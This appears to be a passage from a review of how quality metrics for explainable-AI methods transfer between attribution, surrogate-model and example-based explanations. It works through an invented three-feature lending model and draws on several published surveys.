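# How evaluation methods transfer between attribution, model-based and example-based explanations

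## What are attribution, model-based and example-based explanations?

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the predictions of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a function fitted to data. It takes an input, such as the details of a loan application or the pixels of a medical scan, and returns an output, such as a decision or a probability. If the function has millions of parameters, nobody can tell from looking at them why a particular application failed. Researchers call such a model a black box and have proposed many methods for explaining one. Depending on the method, the explanation may be a score for each feature of the input, a short list of rules, or a slightly different application that would have succeeded.

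An explanation can be wrong, or correct but useless, so researchers have also developed metrics of explanation quality. They designed most of these metrics for one kind of explanation. A percentage that makes sense for a list of rules may have no obvious counterpart for a list of scores, and in that case there is no shared metric for judging which of the two explains a model better.

### The task model and its explanation

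*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) uses the term "task model" for the model that generates the predictions to be explained. This distinguishes it from any second model that serves as an explanation.

A small invented lender can serve as the task model. It looks at three yes-or-no facts about an applicant: steady income (A), low debt (B) and a long credit history (C). It approves the application if A holds and at least one of B and C holds, or A and (B or C). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, there are eight possible applicants, from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), all equally likely. The lender approves three of them: (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1). This model is useful because it is simple enough for a reader to check any explanation of it against how it actually works. Readers can't do this with a real black box. Markus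 and colleagues point out that post-hoc explanations have no ground truth, because nobody knows the real inner workings of the model.

The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to build a model that people can read directly, so that the model is its own explanation. Markus and colleagues call this explainable modelling. They give the example of Caruana and colleagues, who predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia with a model that adds up the separate effects of single features and pairs of features. By reading the model, Caruana and colleagues saw that asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, recognised this as an error and corrected it. However, choosing a readable type of model does not guarantee that people can follow it, since a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

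A post-hoc explanation accompanies a black-box model without changing it, but may misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the task model's behaviour. Many authors, including Markus and colleagues, call this fidelity. When a model is its own explanation, the explanation is faithful by design.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model, while a local one covers a single prediction or the region around one input. A global explanation can also be used for a single case, but Markus and colleagues expect it to be less accurate than a local one.

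### Three families

Markus and colleagues group post-hoc methods by whether the explanation consists of scores (attribution), a model (model-based) or instances (example-based). Each family includes global and local methods. The grouping appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2021. Its authors, who work in medical informatics, wanted to help developers of health-care systems choose a method. They reviewed roughly five years of literature but didn't search it systematically, because they found the terminology too unsettled.

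Attribution methods score or rank the input features. Permutation feature importance, a global method, shuffles the values of one feature and records how much the prediction error rises. Partial dependence plots, also global, show the average effect of a feature on the output. SHAP is a local method that treats the features as players in a game and computes their Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players.

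For the lender, take applicant (1,1,0), who has steady income and low debt but no long credit history. Shapley values require a rule for what the model returns when some features are missing. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proposed one such rule, Baseline Shapley, and *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) mentions its use in explaining adverse credit decisions. Under this rule, features in a set S keep the applicant's values, and all others take their values from a fixed baseline input. Let the baseline be (0,0,0), an applicant whom the lender refuses, and let v(S) be 1 if the lender approves the resulting input and 0 if it refuses. v(S) is 1 for the two sets that contain both A and B, and 0 for the other six.

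The score of a feature is a weighted sum of the differences it makes. For every set S that lacks the feature, one takes v(S with the feature) − v(S) and multiplies it by |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, where |S| is the size of the set and n the number of features. *BSED* (2023), a paper on explaining object detectors, sets out the formula in this form. With n = 3 the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for a set of one and 1/3 for a set of two. For steady income, A, this gives:

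| Set S | v(S with A) − v(S) | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 − 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1 − 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| C | 0 − 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| B, C | 1 − 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The products add up to 1/2. Low debt, B, plays the same part as A and also gets 1/2. Credit history never changes the decision for this applicant, so it gets 0. A quicker way to get these values is to add the three features one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. The decision flips when the later of A and B is added, which is A in three orders and B in the other three.

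The scores sum to 1, the difference between the lender's output for the applicant and its output for the baseline. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes Shapley values as a way of distributing this difference among the features, and prefers the model's average output as the starting point because a single reference input can be arbitrary. The lender's average output is 3/8, and averaging over the missing features instead of setting them to zero changes the scores from 1/2, 1/2 and 0 to 5/12, 7/24 and −1/12. The lack of a long credit history now counts slightly against approval. Both calculations are correct. Sundararajan and Najmi found that different versions of the Shapley value give very different results, and concluded that the well-known proof of its uniqueness therefore does not apply. An explanation that reports the scores 1/2, 1/2 and 0 should therefore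 state that they were calculated against an all-zero baseline.

In the model-based family, the explanation is itself a model. The name refers to the form of the explanation, not to whether a metric needs access to the task model. The family includes task models that people can read directly. Its post-hoc members are surrogates, which are simpler models fitted to the task model's predictions. BETA, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, learns a compact set of decision rules and optimises jointly for faithfulness, interpretability and lack of ambiguity. Bastani and colleagues instead extract a decision tree, which they used to study diabetes risk predictions and to compare the patients of different providers. Markus and colleagues also place the local methods LIME and Anchors in this family, but other reviewers disagree.

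A surrogate for the lender could be the rule "approve if A and B, otherwise refuse".

| Applicant (A,B,C) | Task model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | refuse | refuse |
| (0,0,1) | refuse | refuse |
| (0,1,0) | refuse | refuse |
| (0,1,1) | refuse | refuse |
| (1,0,0) | refuse | refuse |
| (1,0,1) | approve | refuse |
| (1,1,0) | approve | approve |
| (1,1,1) | approve | approve |

The rule is right about applicant (1,1,0) and wrong about (1,0,1), whose credit history makes up for high debt. Because it gives an answer for all eight applicants, it is a global surrogate.

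Example-based explanations consist of instances, which a method either picks from the data or constructs. MMD-critic, by Kim and colleagues, picks prototypes, which are typical instances, and "criticisms", which are instances the prototypes represent badly. Cook's deletion diagnostics identify influential training examples by deleting an instance and measuring how the predictions change. Counterfactuals are constructed instances. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, defines a counterfactual by the minimal changes to feature values that would lead to a different prediction, typically a more favourable one. Markus and colleagues quote a diabetes example from Wachter and colleagues, in which a patient learns that their risk score would have been 0.51 if their serum insulin level had been 154.3.

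For applicant (1,1,0), one counterfactual is (1,0,0), the same person with high debt, whom the lender refuses. It goes from approval to refusal, which is the less usual direction, and shows the applicant what would have led the lender to refuse them. Another counterfactual is (0,1,0), which takes away steady income instead. The lender refuses this applicant too, and the change is just as small. Stefanowski reports that in practice, too, even very similar methods can produce significantly different counterfactuals.

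Markus and colleagues grouped explanation methods into these three families to help people choose among them. Within months, *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations* (Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues, 2021) used the same families to sort evaluation metrics. It drew some boundaries slightly differently, for instance around the influence of training data, but the scheme was recognisably the same.

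### What three families leave out

Later reviewers have classified explanations differently. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications that propose evaluation metrics, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) distinguish five types. Two of these, feature attributions and example explanations, closely match older families. A third, white-box surrogates, is the post-hoc part of the model-based family. The review excludes task models that are directly readable, although its authors think many of the metrics would suit them.

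Concept explanations and natural language explanations do not fit into the older scheme. A concept explanation uses properties at a higher level than single features, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra. Methods usually extract these concepts from the intermediate layers of a network. Detecting a concept in one image is local, but the same concept may occur in many inputs, so its role in the model's behaviour is global. A natural language explanation is a text that justifies a prediction, written either by the task model along with the prediction or by a language model afterwards. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude texts that only put an existing explanation into words. If a program turned the scores 1/2, 1/2, 0 into "approved because of steady income and low debt", they would have the evaluator test the scores.

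The survey by Markus and colleagues also leaves out attribution methods that pass relevance backwards through a neural network, because it covers only post-hoc methods that work with any kind of model. The omitted methods produce a score for each feature, so they fit the attribution family in form.

Dembinsky and colleagues do not present their five types as exclusive either. LIME fits a local surrogate and shows its weights as feature scores. Other methods use a surrogate or an attribution to find counterfactuals. The three families are enough for the lender, whose model has no intermediate layers and generates no text. They cover a smaller share of the explanation methods people now use for image classifiers and language models.

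### Four properties

Markus and colleagues define a good explanation by two qualities, interpretability and faithfulness, and split each in two.

Interpretability, the extent to which a person can understand the explanation, consists of clarity and parsimony. A clear explanation gives a single, unambiguous rationale that is similar for similar inputs. Suppose the lender published two rules in no particular order, "approve if A and B" and "approve if A and C". Both apply to applicant (1,1,1), so the explanation is less clear because it gives two rationales for one decision, even though both rules are true. A parsimonious explanation is compact. Zhou and colleagues add a third part, broadness, which is how generally an explanation applies.

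Faithfulness consists of completeness and soundness. An explanation is complete if it gives enough information to compute the output for a given input, and sound if what it conveys about the task model is true. In the lending example, the attribution is sound relative to its baseline but incomplete, because nobody could work out from 1/2, 1/2, 0 that a long credit history can stand in for low debt. The counterfactual is also sound but incomplete, because it gives the outcome for exactly one other applicant. The surrogate is complete but not sound, because its rule gives an answer for every applicant and one of those answers is false.

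Markus and colleagues hold that a model-based explanation always satisfies completeness. For the surrogate, this means only that the rule is enough to compute *an* output, which for (1,0,1) differs from the task model's output. If completeness required the task model's output, an explanation could not be complete without being sound, and the two parts of faithfulness would no longer be separate.

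The word "completeness" causes a second difficulty. Markus and colleagues note that in the attribution literature it also means that scores add up to the change in the output. The lender's attribution is complete in that sense, since 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 = 1, but incomplete by Markus and colleagues' definition. Two researchers could therefore correctly report opposite results on "completeness" for the same three numbers.

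### Automatic metrics and studies with people

Automatic metrics and human studies are the two broad ways to test whether an explanation has such properties. An automatic metric is a formula that a computer evaluates from the explanation, usually together with the task model or the data, without human participants. Examples are the percentage of inputs on which a surrogate agrees with the task model and the depth of a decision tree. In a human study, researchers give people explanations and observe what they do or ask what they think.

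Doshi-Velez and Kim introduced the usual terms for three kinds of evaluation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with their intended users on a real task, such as doctors using a diagnostic system. Human-grounded evaluation tests them with lay people on simpler tasks. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses automatic metrics as proxies for how much an explanation would help people.

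Markus and colleagues acknowledge that studies with users in real tasks give the strongest evidence, but these studies are slow and expensive, their results depend on who takes part, and few researchers run them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a human study. The keyword search could have missed studies described in unusual wording, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the overall result.

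Studies with people do not replace automatic metrics, because the two can measure different things. Stefanowski describes an online survey, a master's project by Zofia Frackowiak, in which 148 respondents saw photographs of well-known animals with explanations from three methods and picked the best. ProtoPNet, a network that works with prototypes, received 1,045 points, and the other two methods received 763 and 643. Frackowiak had to redraw every method's output in one graphical style before the survey, because the different formats had confused people in the pilot. The respondents could then compare methods built on different principles on a single scale, but that scale measured preference, not how accurately each method describes the network.

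Dembinsky and colleagues also stress that an explanation people find plausible may not be faithful. For example, "Approve if A and B, otherwise refuse" sounds like prudent lending, and a loan officer might prefer it to a table of fractions, but it is wrong about applicant (1,0,1). When an explanation looks odd, a person cannot tell whether the method failed or the model reasons oddly.

### Three meanings of transfer

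Dembinsky and colleagues write that metrics for one type of explanation "often transfer to others", but they find that researchers rarely use a metric beyond one or two types. In their overview of metrics, a plain tick can mark a reported use, and a tick in brackets a merely plausible one. Both ticks concern whether a metric applies, but the statement that a metric transfers may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

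The weakest claim is that one can compute the metric on an explanation from another family. For example, the agreement rate is the share of inputs on which a surrogate and the task model give the same prediction, and it is 7/8 for the lender's surrogate. The attribution 1/2, 1/2, 0 makes no predictions, so it has no agreement rate by itself. An evaluator could turn it into predictions by adding up the scores of the features an applicant has and approving the applicant if the total is at least 1. This rule approves only (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), and its agreement rate is also 7/8.

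A stronger claim is that the metric still measures the same property, but this isn't true of the 7/8 score. For the surrogate, the missing eighth is a real error in the explanation. The attribution contains no error, since it describes only one applicant against one baseline. The mistake about (1,0,1) arises because the evaluator turned local scores into a rule for everybody, so the 7/8 measures that rule rather than the attribution.

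A property can carry over from one type of explanation to another even if the formula for measuring it does not. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no single implementation of evaluation metrics can serve all explanation methods. This conclusion still allows different tests of the same property, such as one test of soundness for surrogates and another for attributions.

The strongest claim is that scores are comparable across families, so that a better score in one family means a better explanation than a worse score in another. A metric can keep its meaning across families without its scores being comparable. For example, stability, the degree to which similar inputs receive similar explanations, applies to both attributions and counterfactuals. But a shift of 0.2 in a feature's score and a change of counterfactual from (1,0,0) to (0,1,0) have no common unit, so we can't tell which explanation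 changed more.

Computing time nearly passes all three tests. Anyone can time any method, and seconds are comparable across families. But a global surrogate only has to be fitted once, whereas an attribution method has to run again for each applicant, so which is faster depends on how many applicants want an explanation.

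## Which metrics depend on the model, and how many cross families?

Most metrics of explanation quality depend on a model in some way, which limits where researchers can use them. "Model dependent" has several meanings. Explaining a black box can involve two models, the task model and a surrogate, and a metric can depend on either.

### Three kinds of dependence

Some metrics apply to only one form of explaining model. Tree depth, for instance, is the number of tests on the longest path through a decision tree. Written as a tree, the surrogate "approve if A and B, otherwise refuse" tests steady income and then low debt, so its depth is 2. A tree that matched the lender exactly would sometimes have to test credit history as well, so its depth would be 3. Depth can be counted without seeing any of the lender's decisions, but linear formulas and lists of feature scores have no depth to count.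 Markus and colleagues call the usual size metrics "model dependent" for this reason. Zhou and colleagues use "model-agnostic" for metrics without this restriction, such as the number of Boolean and arithmetic operations needed to run the explaining model on one input. This count works for trees, rules and linear formulas, but it still requires a model that someone can run.

The agreement rate depends on the task model instead. To calculate the 7/8 for the lender's surrogate, an evaluator needs the lender's decisions on all eight applicants, but the lender could keep its rule secret. Other metrics require changing the task model itself. In one test, the evaluator randomises a neural network's parameters and checks whether the explanations change.

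A score can also mix the quality of the explanation with the quality of the task model when evaluators compare the explanation with the reasons human experts would give. Suppose credit experts think a lender should consider only income and debt, and the evaluator scores an attribution by the share of its highlighted features that are on the experts' list. For applicant (1,0,1), Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to steady income, 0 to low debt and 1/2 to credit history. This attribution is accurate relative to the all-zero baseline, but it scores only 50% because the lender uses credit history, which the experts would leave out. An invented attribution of 1/2, 1/2, 0 would score 100%, even though this applicant has high debt.

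Markus and colleagues see this weakness in all tests that measure an attribution method's performance directly, whether against an artificial ground truth or by changing the input. If the result is poor, the evaluator cannot tell whether the attribution method or the task model caused it. Dembinsky and colleagues report a partial remedy from Fan and colleagues, who recommend testing only on inputs that the task model predicts correctly and with enough confidence. But this would not help with applicant (1,0,1) if she repaid her loan, because the lender would have been right to approve her even though the experts reject its reason.

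A metric can require the task model without being affected by the model's quality, and it can be affected by that quality without requiring the model. The agreement rate requires the task model's outputs, but a surrogate that perfectly copies a terrible lending model still scores 100%. Comparing an attribution with the experts' list doesn't require running the lending model again once the attribution exists, yet the model's quality affects the score. It can also affect the agreement rate if the evaluator changes the reference. Dembinsky and colleagues mention a version by Moradi and Samwald that can compare the surrogate with the true labels in the data instead of the task model's predictions, in which case a surrogate scores lower for faithfully reproducing the task model's mistakes.

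### Five levels of access

Dembinsky and colleagues sort metrics into five levels of "contextuality", which is how far the evaluator has to observe or interfere with the task model and its data. They count groups of similar metrics, and have 41 groups.

| Level | What the evaluator works with | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | The explanation and the raw inputs | 13 | Overlap: how many inputs fall under more than one rule |
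| Model observation | Also the task model's outputs or internal activations | 13 | Agreement rate |
| Input intervention | Outputs or explanations for altered inputs | 7 | Removing the features with the highest scores |
| Model intervention | An altered or retrained task model | 6 | Randomising the model's parameters |
| Special set-up | Data with known reasons, or a model with known workings | 2 | Comparing explanations with a readable model's actual logic |

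The lender can illustrate all five. Only (1,1,1) satisfies both of the unordered rules "approve if A and B" and "approve if A and C", so their overlap is 1/8, which one can calculate without the lender. The agreement rate requires the lender's decisions. For an input intervention, the evaluator removes the steady income of applicant (1,1,0) and the approval becomes a refusal, as expected from the high score for steady income. The lender has no parameters to randomise, but the evaluator could replace its eight decisions with coin flips and check that the explanations change. The lender is already an example of the special set-up because its rule is known, so a researcher can test whether an attribution method explains the lender correctly before trusting it with a black box.

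Only two groups require a special set-up, but one of them, comparing explanations with data that contain known or human-annotated reasons, has the most sources of any group (119).

A practical boundary separates input intervention from model intervention. After it, evaluators move from examining explanations of the model in use to examining how an explanation method behaves on a changed model or in an artificial setting. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that only the first three levels, which contain 33 of the 41 groups, can show how good an explanation is where people use it. The other eight groups are mainly for researchers who compare methods. A well-known example is "remove and retrain" by Hooker and colleagues, which deletes the supposedly important features from the training data and retrains the model. Zhou and colleagues object that the retrained model may reveal little about how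 the original one decides. A bank checking whether its letter to one applicant is accurate would learn little from the result.

The review seems to have swapped two groups of metrics. One group measures how much information an explanation shares with the task model's output. The review places it at the explanation-only level, although calculating it requires that output. The other group measures how much information the explanation shares with the input, which requires no task model, but the review places it under model observation. Swapping them back would not change the counts of 13 and 13.

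### Any task model, but one kind of explanation

These levels describe how much access to the task model a metric needs, and we can infer little from them about which explanations it fits. Overlap, for example, requires no task model but works only for rules.

Dembinsky and colleagues found that most metrics work with any black-box model and any data format, so they did not classify metrics by either, but they did classify them by type of explanation. The formulas show why the type of explanation restricts a metric much more than the model does. Let f be the task model and x an input. For a surrogate g, the evaluator counts the inputs for which g(x) = f(x). For a counterfactual z, the usual check is whether f(z) ≠ f(x), meaning that the changed input gets a different prediction. Both formulas accept any f that returns decisions, whether it is a neural network, the lender or a committee of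 loan officers, but each formula needs a particular type of explanation.

However, the evaluator can't swap g and z. The counterfactual (1,0,0) can't replace g because it is a single applicant and makes no predictions about others, and the rule "approve if A and B, otherwise refuse" can't replace z because it isn't an applicant. The attribution 1/2, 1/2, 0 fits neither formula, because it makes no predictions and can't describe an applicant, who either has a steady income or doesn't. Tests that remove the most important features first also need a ranking of the features, which a counterfactual or a set of rules doesn't directly provide.

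A metric can also be restricted to only some of the methods in a family. Sufficiency, one measure of faithfulness, is the probability that an input the explanation applies to gets the same prediction as the input explained. If the explanation for applicant (1,1,0) is the rule "A and B", it applies to (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The lender approves both, so sufficiency is 1. If the explanation is instead the scores 1/2, 1/2, 0, it is unclear which other applicants it applies to. *DISCRET* (2024), a paper on explaining estimates of treatment effects, therefore reports sufficiency only for methods that can produce rules. A linear surrogate around one input belongs to the same family as a rule, but it is also unclear which other inputs it applies to unless someone specifies the region it covers.

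In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues also list no metric for surrogates at the level of special set-ups. They suspect that this is because several equivalent surrogates may exist, so nobody can name one correct answer. In the lender example, "approve if A and (B or C)" and "approve if (A and B) or (A and C)" are worded differently but always give the same decision. A test that accepted only one of them would mark down a perfect explanation.

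### What three surveys counted

Markus and colleagues asked whether each kind of explanation satisfies each of their four properties by definition and, if not, whether a general quantitative metric exists.

| Explanation | Scope | Clarity | Parsimony | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable task model | whole model | satisfied* | metric | satisfied | satisfied |
| Surrogate | global | satisfied* | metric | satisfied | metric |
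| Surrogate | local | no metric | metric | satisfied | metric |
| Attribution | global | satisfied | satisfied** | no metric | metric |
| Attribution | local | metric | satisfied** | no metric | metric |
| Example-based | global | satisfied | satisfied** | no metric | no metric |
| Example-based | local | no metric | satisfied** | no metric | no metric |

\* If the model cannot give several rationales for one prediction. \*\* If a person can understand the feature or instance.

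The "satisfied" entries rest on arguments rather than measurements, and the arguments vary in quality. Markus and colleagues consider attributions parsimonious because they carry limited information. That is reasonable for the lender's three scores, but much less so for an image, where an attribution may contain a score for every pixel. Writing only months later, Zhou and colleagues did list a simplicity metric for attributions, which counts how many of the top-ranked features are enough to reach a chosen level of performance.

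Soundness is the only property in the table with metrics in more than one family, but the two families that have them share none. For surrogates, Markus and colleagues cite the agreement rate. For attributions, they cite tests that perturb the input and tests of whether the scores obey certain axioms. One such axiom requires that two models with identical outputs receive identical attributions.

Markus and colleagues knew of no evaluation method for example-based explanations, and suggested this was because few example-based methods exist and these have different aims. But they may have overlooked metrics that were part of the explanation methods themselves. They cite Wachter and colleagues for a way of generating counterfactuals, while Dembinsky and colleagues cite the same 2017 paper as a source of metrics for how small a counterfactual's changes are, whether it changes the prediction,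 and how varied a set of counterfactuals is. Methods of this kind often optimise some of these quantities while constructing a counterfactual, so a reader could easily see them only as part of the method. This also makes them weaker as tests, since a method that minimises the size of the change will do well on a metric that measures it.

Zhou and colleagues listed 17 metrics: ten for attributions, five for model-based explanations and two for example-based ones. No metric appears under two families. Zhou and colleagues found that the metrics for model-based and example-based explanations mainly evaluate parsimony, or simplicity, while those for attributions mainly evaluate soundness. This is clear for model-based explanations, where four of the five metrics concern simplicity and the fifth is the agreement rate. It is doubtful for example-based explanations. One of the two metrics measures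 how badly a set of examples represents the data, which the survey describes as a measure of fidelity, and the other measures the diversity of the examples. Simplicity is involved only through the number of examples used to calculate these metrics.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that no single implementation fits all methods because the perceived quality of an explanation depends on the user and on what that user wants to know. This is a good reason to doubt that one number could capture how useful an explanation is to everyone, but a weaker reason to doubt that, say, a repeatability test could work for both rules and scores. The survey also reports no failed attempts to transfer a metric.

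By 2025, Dembinsky and colleagues had found more than 400 metrics in 362 sources and combined those with similar methods into the 41 groups. The following table shows how many groups suit each of their five types of explanation, whether that use has been reported or is only plausible.

| Type of explanation | Reported use | Plausible only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 25 | 0 | 25 |
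| Examples | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Surrogates | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Concepts | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Natural language | 2 | 15 | 17 |

Part of the pattern that Zhou and colleagues described still holds. Twelve of the 25 groups for attributions concern faithfulness at least in part. The pattern no longer holds for surrogates, where four of the eleven groups with a reported use concern faithfulness and only two concern parsimony. The agreement rate alone has 34 sources, the oldest from 1995, so it was in use well before the earlier survey. For example-based explanations, the most common concern is plausibility, which seven of the fifteen groups with a reported use address, for instance by checking whether a counterfactual resembles real data.

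Fifteen of the 41 groups suit all five types of explanation, 19 suit only one, and the remaining seven suit two or three. Most of the 15 depend little on what a particular explanation contains. Three record an explanation's size, the share of inputs that get an explanation, or the time it takes to produce one. The other twelve compare explanations with each other, for instance before and after a small change to the input, which requires only a measure of how similar two explanations of the same type are. The 19 groups tied to one type more often use the explanation itself, by running a surrogate or giving a counterfactual to the task model, so the obstacle of g and z applies to them.

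Much of this transfer is hypothetical. The last table contains 110 pairings of a metric group with a type of explanation, and 51 of them are only plausible. In each of the 51, the metric already has a reported use for attributions, and the authors think it might also suit another type of explanation. They do not suggest that any metric used only for surrogates or examples might work for attributions. They regard the shortage of actual transfers as a missed opportunity.

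Some of the "plausible only" pairings may already have been tried. Dembinsky and colleagues included only papers that propose a metric or a new variant of one, and they did not search for later papers that cite those. A study that ran an existing randomisation test on surrogates without changing it would therefore be missing from the review. The 51 pairings are an upper limit on what remains untried, and the true number is unknown.

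### Transfers with a reported use

Five groups of metrics have a reported use with attributions, surrogates and examples, the three categories of the older division. Dembinsky and colleagues do not give this number, but one can get it by combining their overview table with the appendix, which describes each group and lists its types.

| Metric group | Sources | What evaluators measure |
|---|---|---|
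| Size | 51 | Relevant features, rules or tree depth, or number of examples |
| Input coverage | 8 | Share of inputs that get a valid explanation |
| Repeatability | 11 | Similarity of explanations across repeated runs |
| Running time | 34 | Time taken to produce an explanation |
| Stability | 19 | Similarity of explanations for similar inputs |

One more group has a reported use for attributions and examples but not for surrogates. It tests whether an explanation still holds for other models trained on the same data. The other 35 groups each have a reported use in at most one of the three families.

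Reported use in three families is weak evidence of transfer. It means that someone has used a metric from the group in each family, possibly in unrelated papers with different formulas. Size is the clearest example, because tree depth and the number of examples have no common unit.

Input coverage uses the same unit for rules and examples, but the meaning of a "valid" explanation changes. For rules, an input counts if at least one rule applies to it. The lender's two approval rules, with no instruction for everyone else, cover the three approved applicants, or 3/8. For a global set of examples, an input counts if one of the examples is similar enough. Suppose the lender publishes (1,1,0) as a typical approval and (0,0,0) as a typical refusal. If "similar enough" allows one changed fact, these two prototypes cover six of the eight applicants and miss (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). If it allows two,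 they cover everyone. The prototypes therefore score higher than the rules, but how much higher depends on a threshold that the evaluator chose. A high score also need not mean that the prototypes are informative. With two changes allowed, the approved applicant (1,0,1) counts as covered, even though it is equally far from the typical approval and the typical refusal.

Repeatability comes closer to a true transfer. It matters for explanation methods that involve chance, and one version measures the percentage of repeated runs on the same input that give identical explanations. This percentage measures the same property in every family, but it can still mislead. A method that estimates Shapley values from random samples might give steady income a score of 0.49 in one run and 0.52 in the next, so two runs almost never match exactly. A counterfactual search for applicant (1,1,0) that chooses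 at random between (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) will match in half of all pairs of runs. The search gets the better score even though its explanation can change from debt to income between runs, while the small changes in the Shapley estimates would hardly mislead anyone. Evaluators can measure similarity instead of exact identity, but then each family needs its own measure and the common percentage is lost.

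None of the five groups tests faithfulness, which Dembinsky and colleagues consider the foundation of evaluation. They link 21 of their 41 groups to it, 18 fully and three in part. According to the appendix, twelve of these have a reported use for attributions, four for surrogates, four for examples, and one for concept explanations only. On this reading, no faithfulness metric has a reported use in more than one of the three families.

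Each family has a popular test of its own, so neglect can't be the reason. Removing features in order of importance has 75 sources for attribution, the agreement rate has 34 for model-based explanations, and checking that a counterfactual changes the prediction has 18 for example-based ones. Dembinsky and colleagues consider some of the attribution tests plausible for surrogates and examples too, including the randomisation tests and a comparison of explanations with random ones. Both again require only a measure of similarity.

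At least one faithfulness metric has been applied in all three families, but the labels obscure this. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines consistency as the probability that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. It applies this metric to rules, to the feature scores of LIME and SHAP, and to explanations that consist of a nearby prototype. The paper also defines sufficiency, but sets it aside for feature scores because it is unclear which other inputs the scores apply to. The review by Dembinsky and colleagues lists the paper in a group called "sufficiency", with a reported use for concept explanations only, but the calculation it describes there is consistency. Correcting that entry raises the number of faithfulness metrics applied in all three families from zero to one.

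## Can the simplicity of different kinds of explanation be compared?

Dembinsky and colleagues found size metrics in use for attributions, surrogates and examples, but evaluators count different things in each family. Sizes are hard to compare even within the model-based family, because people can write the same model in several ways, each with its own size.

### One lending rule in three forms

Markus and colleagues divide the usual size metrics for models into two groups. Some count parts, such as the rules in a list, the features a tree uses or the non-zero weights in a linear formula. Others measure how complex the relations between features are, for instance by the length of the rules or the depth of a tree. They call these metrics model dependent.

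Here are three ways to write the lender's rule, A and (B or C), all of which give the same decision for all eight applicants:

| Form | How it decides | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Test A. If yes, test B. If B is no, test C. | 3 splits, depth 3 |
| Rules | Approve if A and B. Approve if A and C. Otherwise refuse. | 2 rules, 4 conditions |
| Weighted sum | Approve if 2A + B + C is at least 3. | 3 non-zero weights |

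The last column cannot show which form is simplest, because splits, conditions and weights are different things. Splits and conditions are similar in that each checks one fact, but weights require the reader to do arithmetic and compare the total with a threshold.

The size can change even if the form stays the same. A tree that tests low debt first needs four splits, because it has to test steady income on two separate branches. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) measured how often different trees compute the same decision function. For several datasets, they collected all the trees that perform nearly as well as the best one, where performance combines the error rate with a penalty for each leaf. On data about people released from prison, they found about 12,800 such trees but only about 2,100 different decision functions. On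 data about shopping coupons, they found 666 trees but only 55 functions.

One remedy is to measure every tree or rule list in its shortest form. McTavish and colleagues convert each tree into a minimal list of rules, so equivalent trees get the same list. This works well for small trees, but *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) shows that the conversion can take exponential time and memory for some trees. The shortest form also depends on which forms the evaluator allows. The lender's logic needs four conditions as a plain list of rules, but only three when written as "A and (B or C)".

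### Counting the steps

Another approach is to measure the work of using a model instead of counting its parts. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, proposed the runtime operation count, which is the count of arithmetic and Boolean operations mentioned earlier. It works for any model that runs as a program, including a neural network.

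The count still depends on how someone writes the model. For applicant (1,1,0), the tree needs two tests, and the weighted sum needs six operations (three multiplications, two additions and a comparison). A programmer who leaves out the two multiplications by 1 would get four. The tree's count also varies between applicants. It takes one test to refuse anyone without steady income but three tests for (1,0,1), while the weighted sum needs six operations for every applicant.

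The evaluator must also decide what counts as an operation. Slack and colleagues include the steps a computer takes to look up a feature and to check whether it has reached the end of a branch. In their example, a path with five tests takes 17 operations and one with ten tests takes 32. At that rate, the two tests for (1,1,0) take eight operations. The weighted sum's count of six leaves out its own feature lookups, so these numbers don't show that the tree is more complex. The two counts are comparable only if the evaluator applies the same conventions to both.

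### Measuring the function

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, avoid the problem of different forms by looking only at what goes into a model and what comes out. They split the model's output into three parts:

output = average output + main effects + interactions

A main effect is the part of the output that depends on one feature alone. The interactions are what remains of the output after subtracting the average and all the main effects. Molnar and colleagues use this division to define three measures.

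The number of features used is the number of features that can change the output. To estimate it, the evaluator samples inputs, replaces one feature's value with a different value from the data, and checks whether any prediction changes. The sample has to be large enough to catch features that rarely change a prediction. When Molnar and colleagues tested this on decision trees for house prices, the estimate was off by 0.28 features on average with ten sampled inputs, by 0.02 with 50 and by 0 with 500. For the lender, all three features can change a decision, so the result is 3.

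Main effect complexity is the average number of parameters needed to describe a feature's main effect, with more weight for features whose effects vary more. The evaluator plots how the output changes on average with a feature and approximates the curve with straight segments, adding segments until they explain, say, 95% of its variation. A straight line has a complexity of 1, and a curve with bends has a higher complexity. Each of the lender's features has only two values, so a straight line always fits and the model's main effect complexity is 1.

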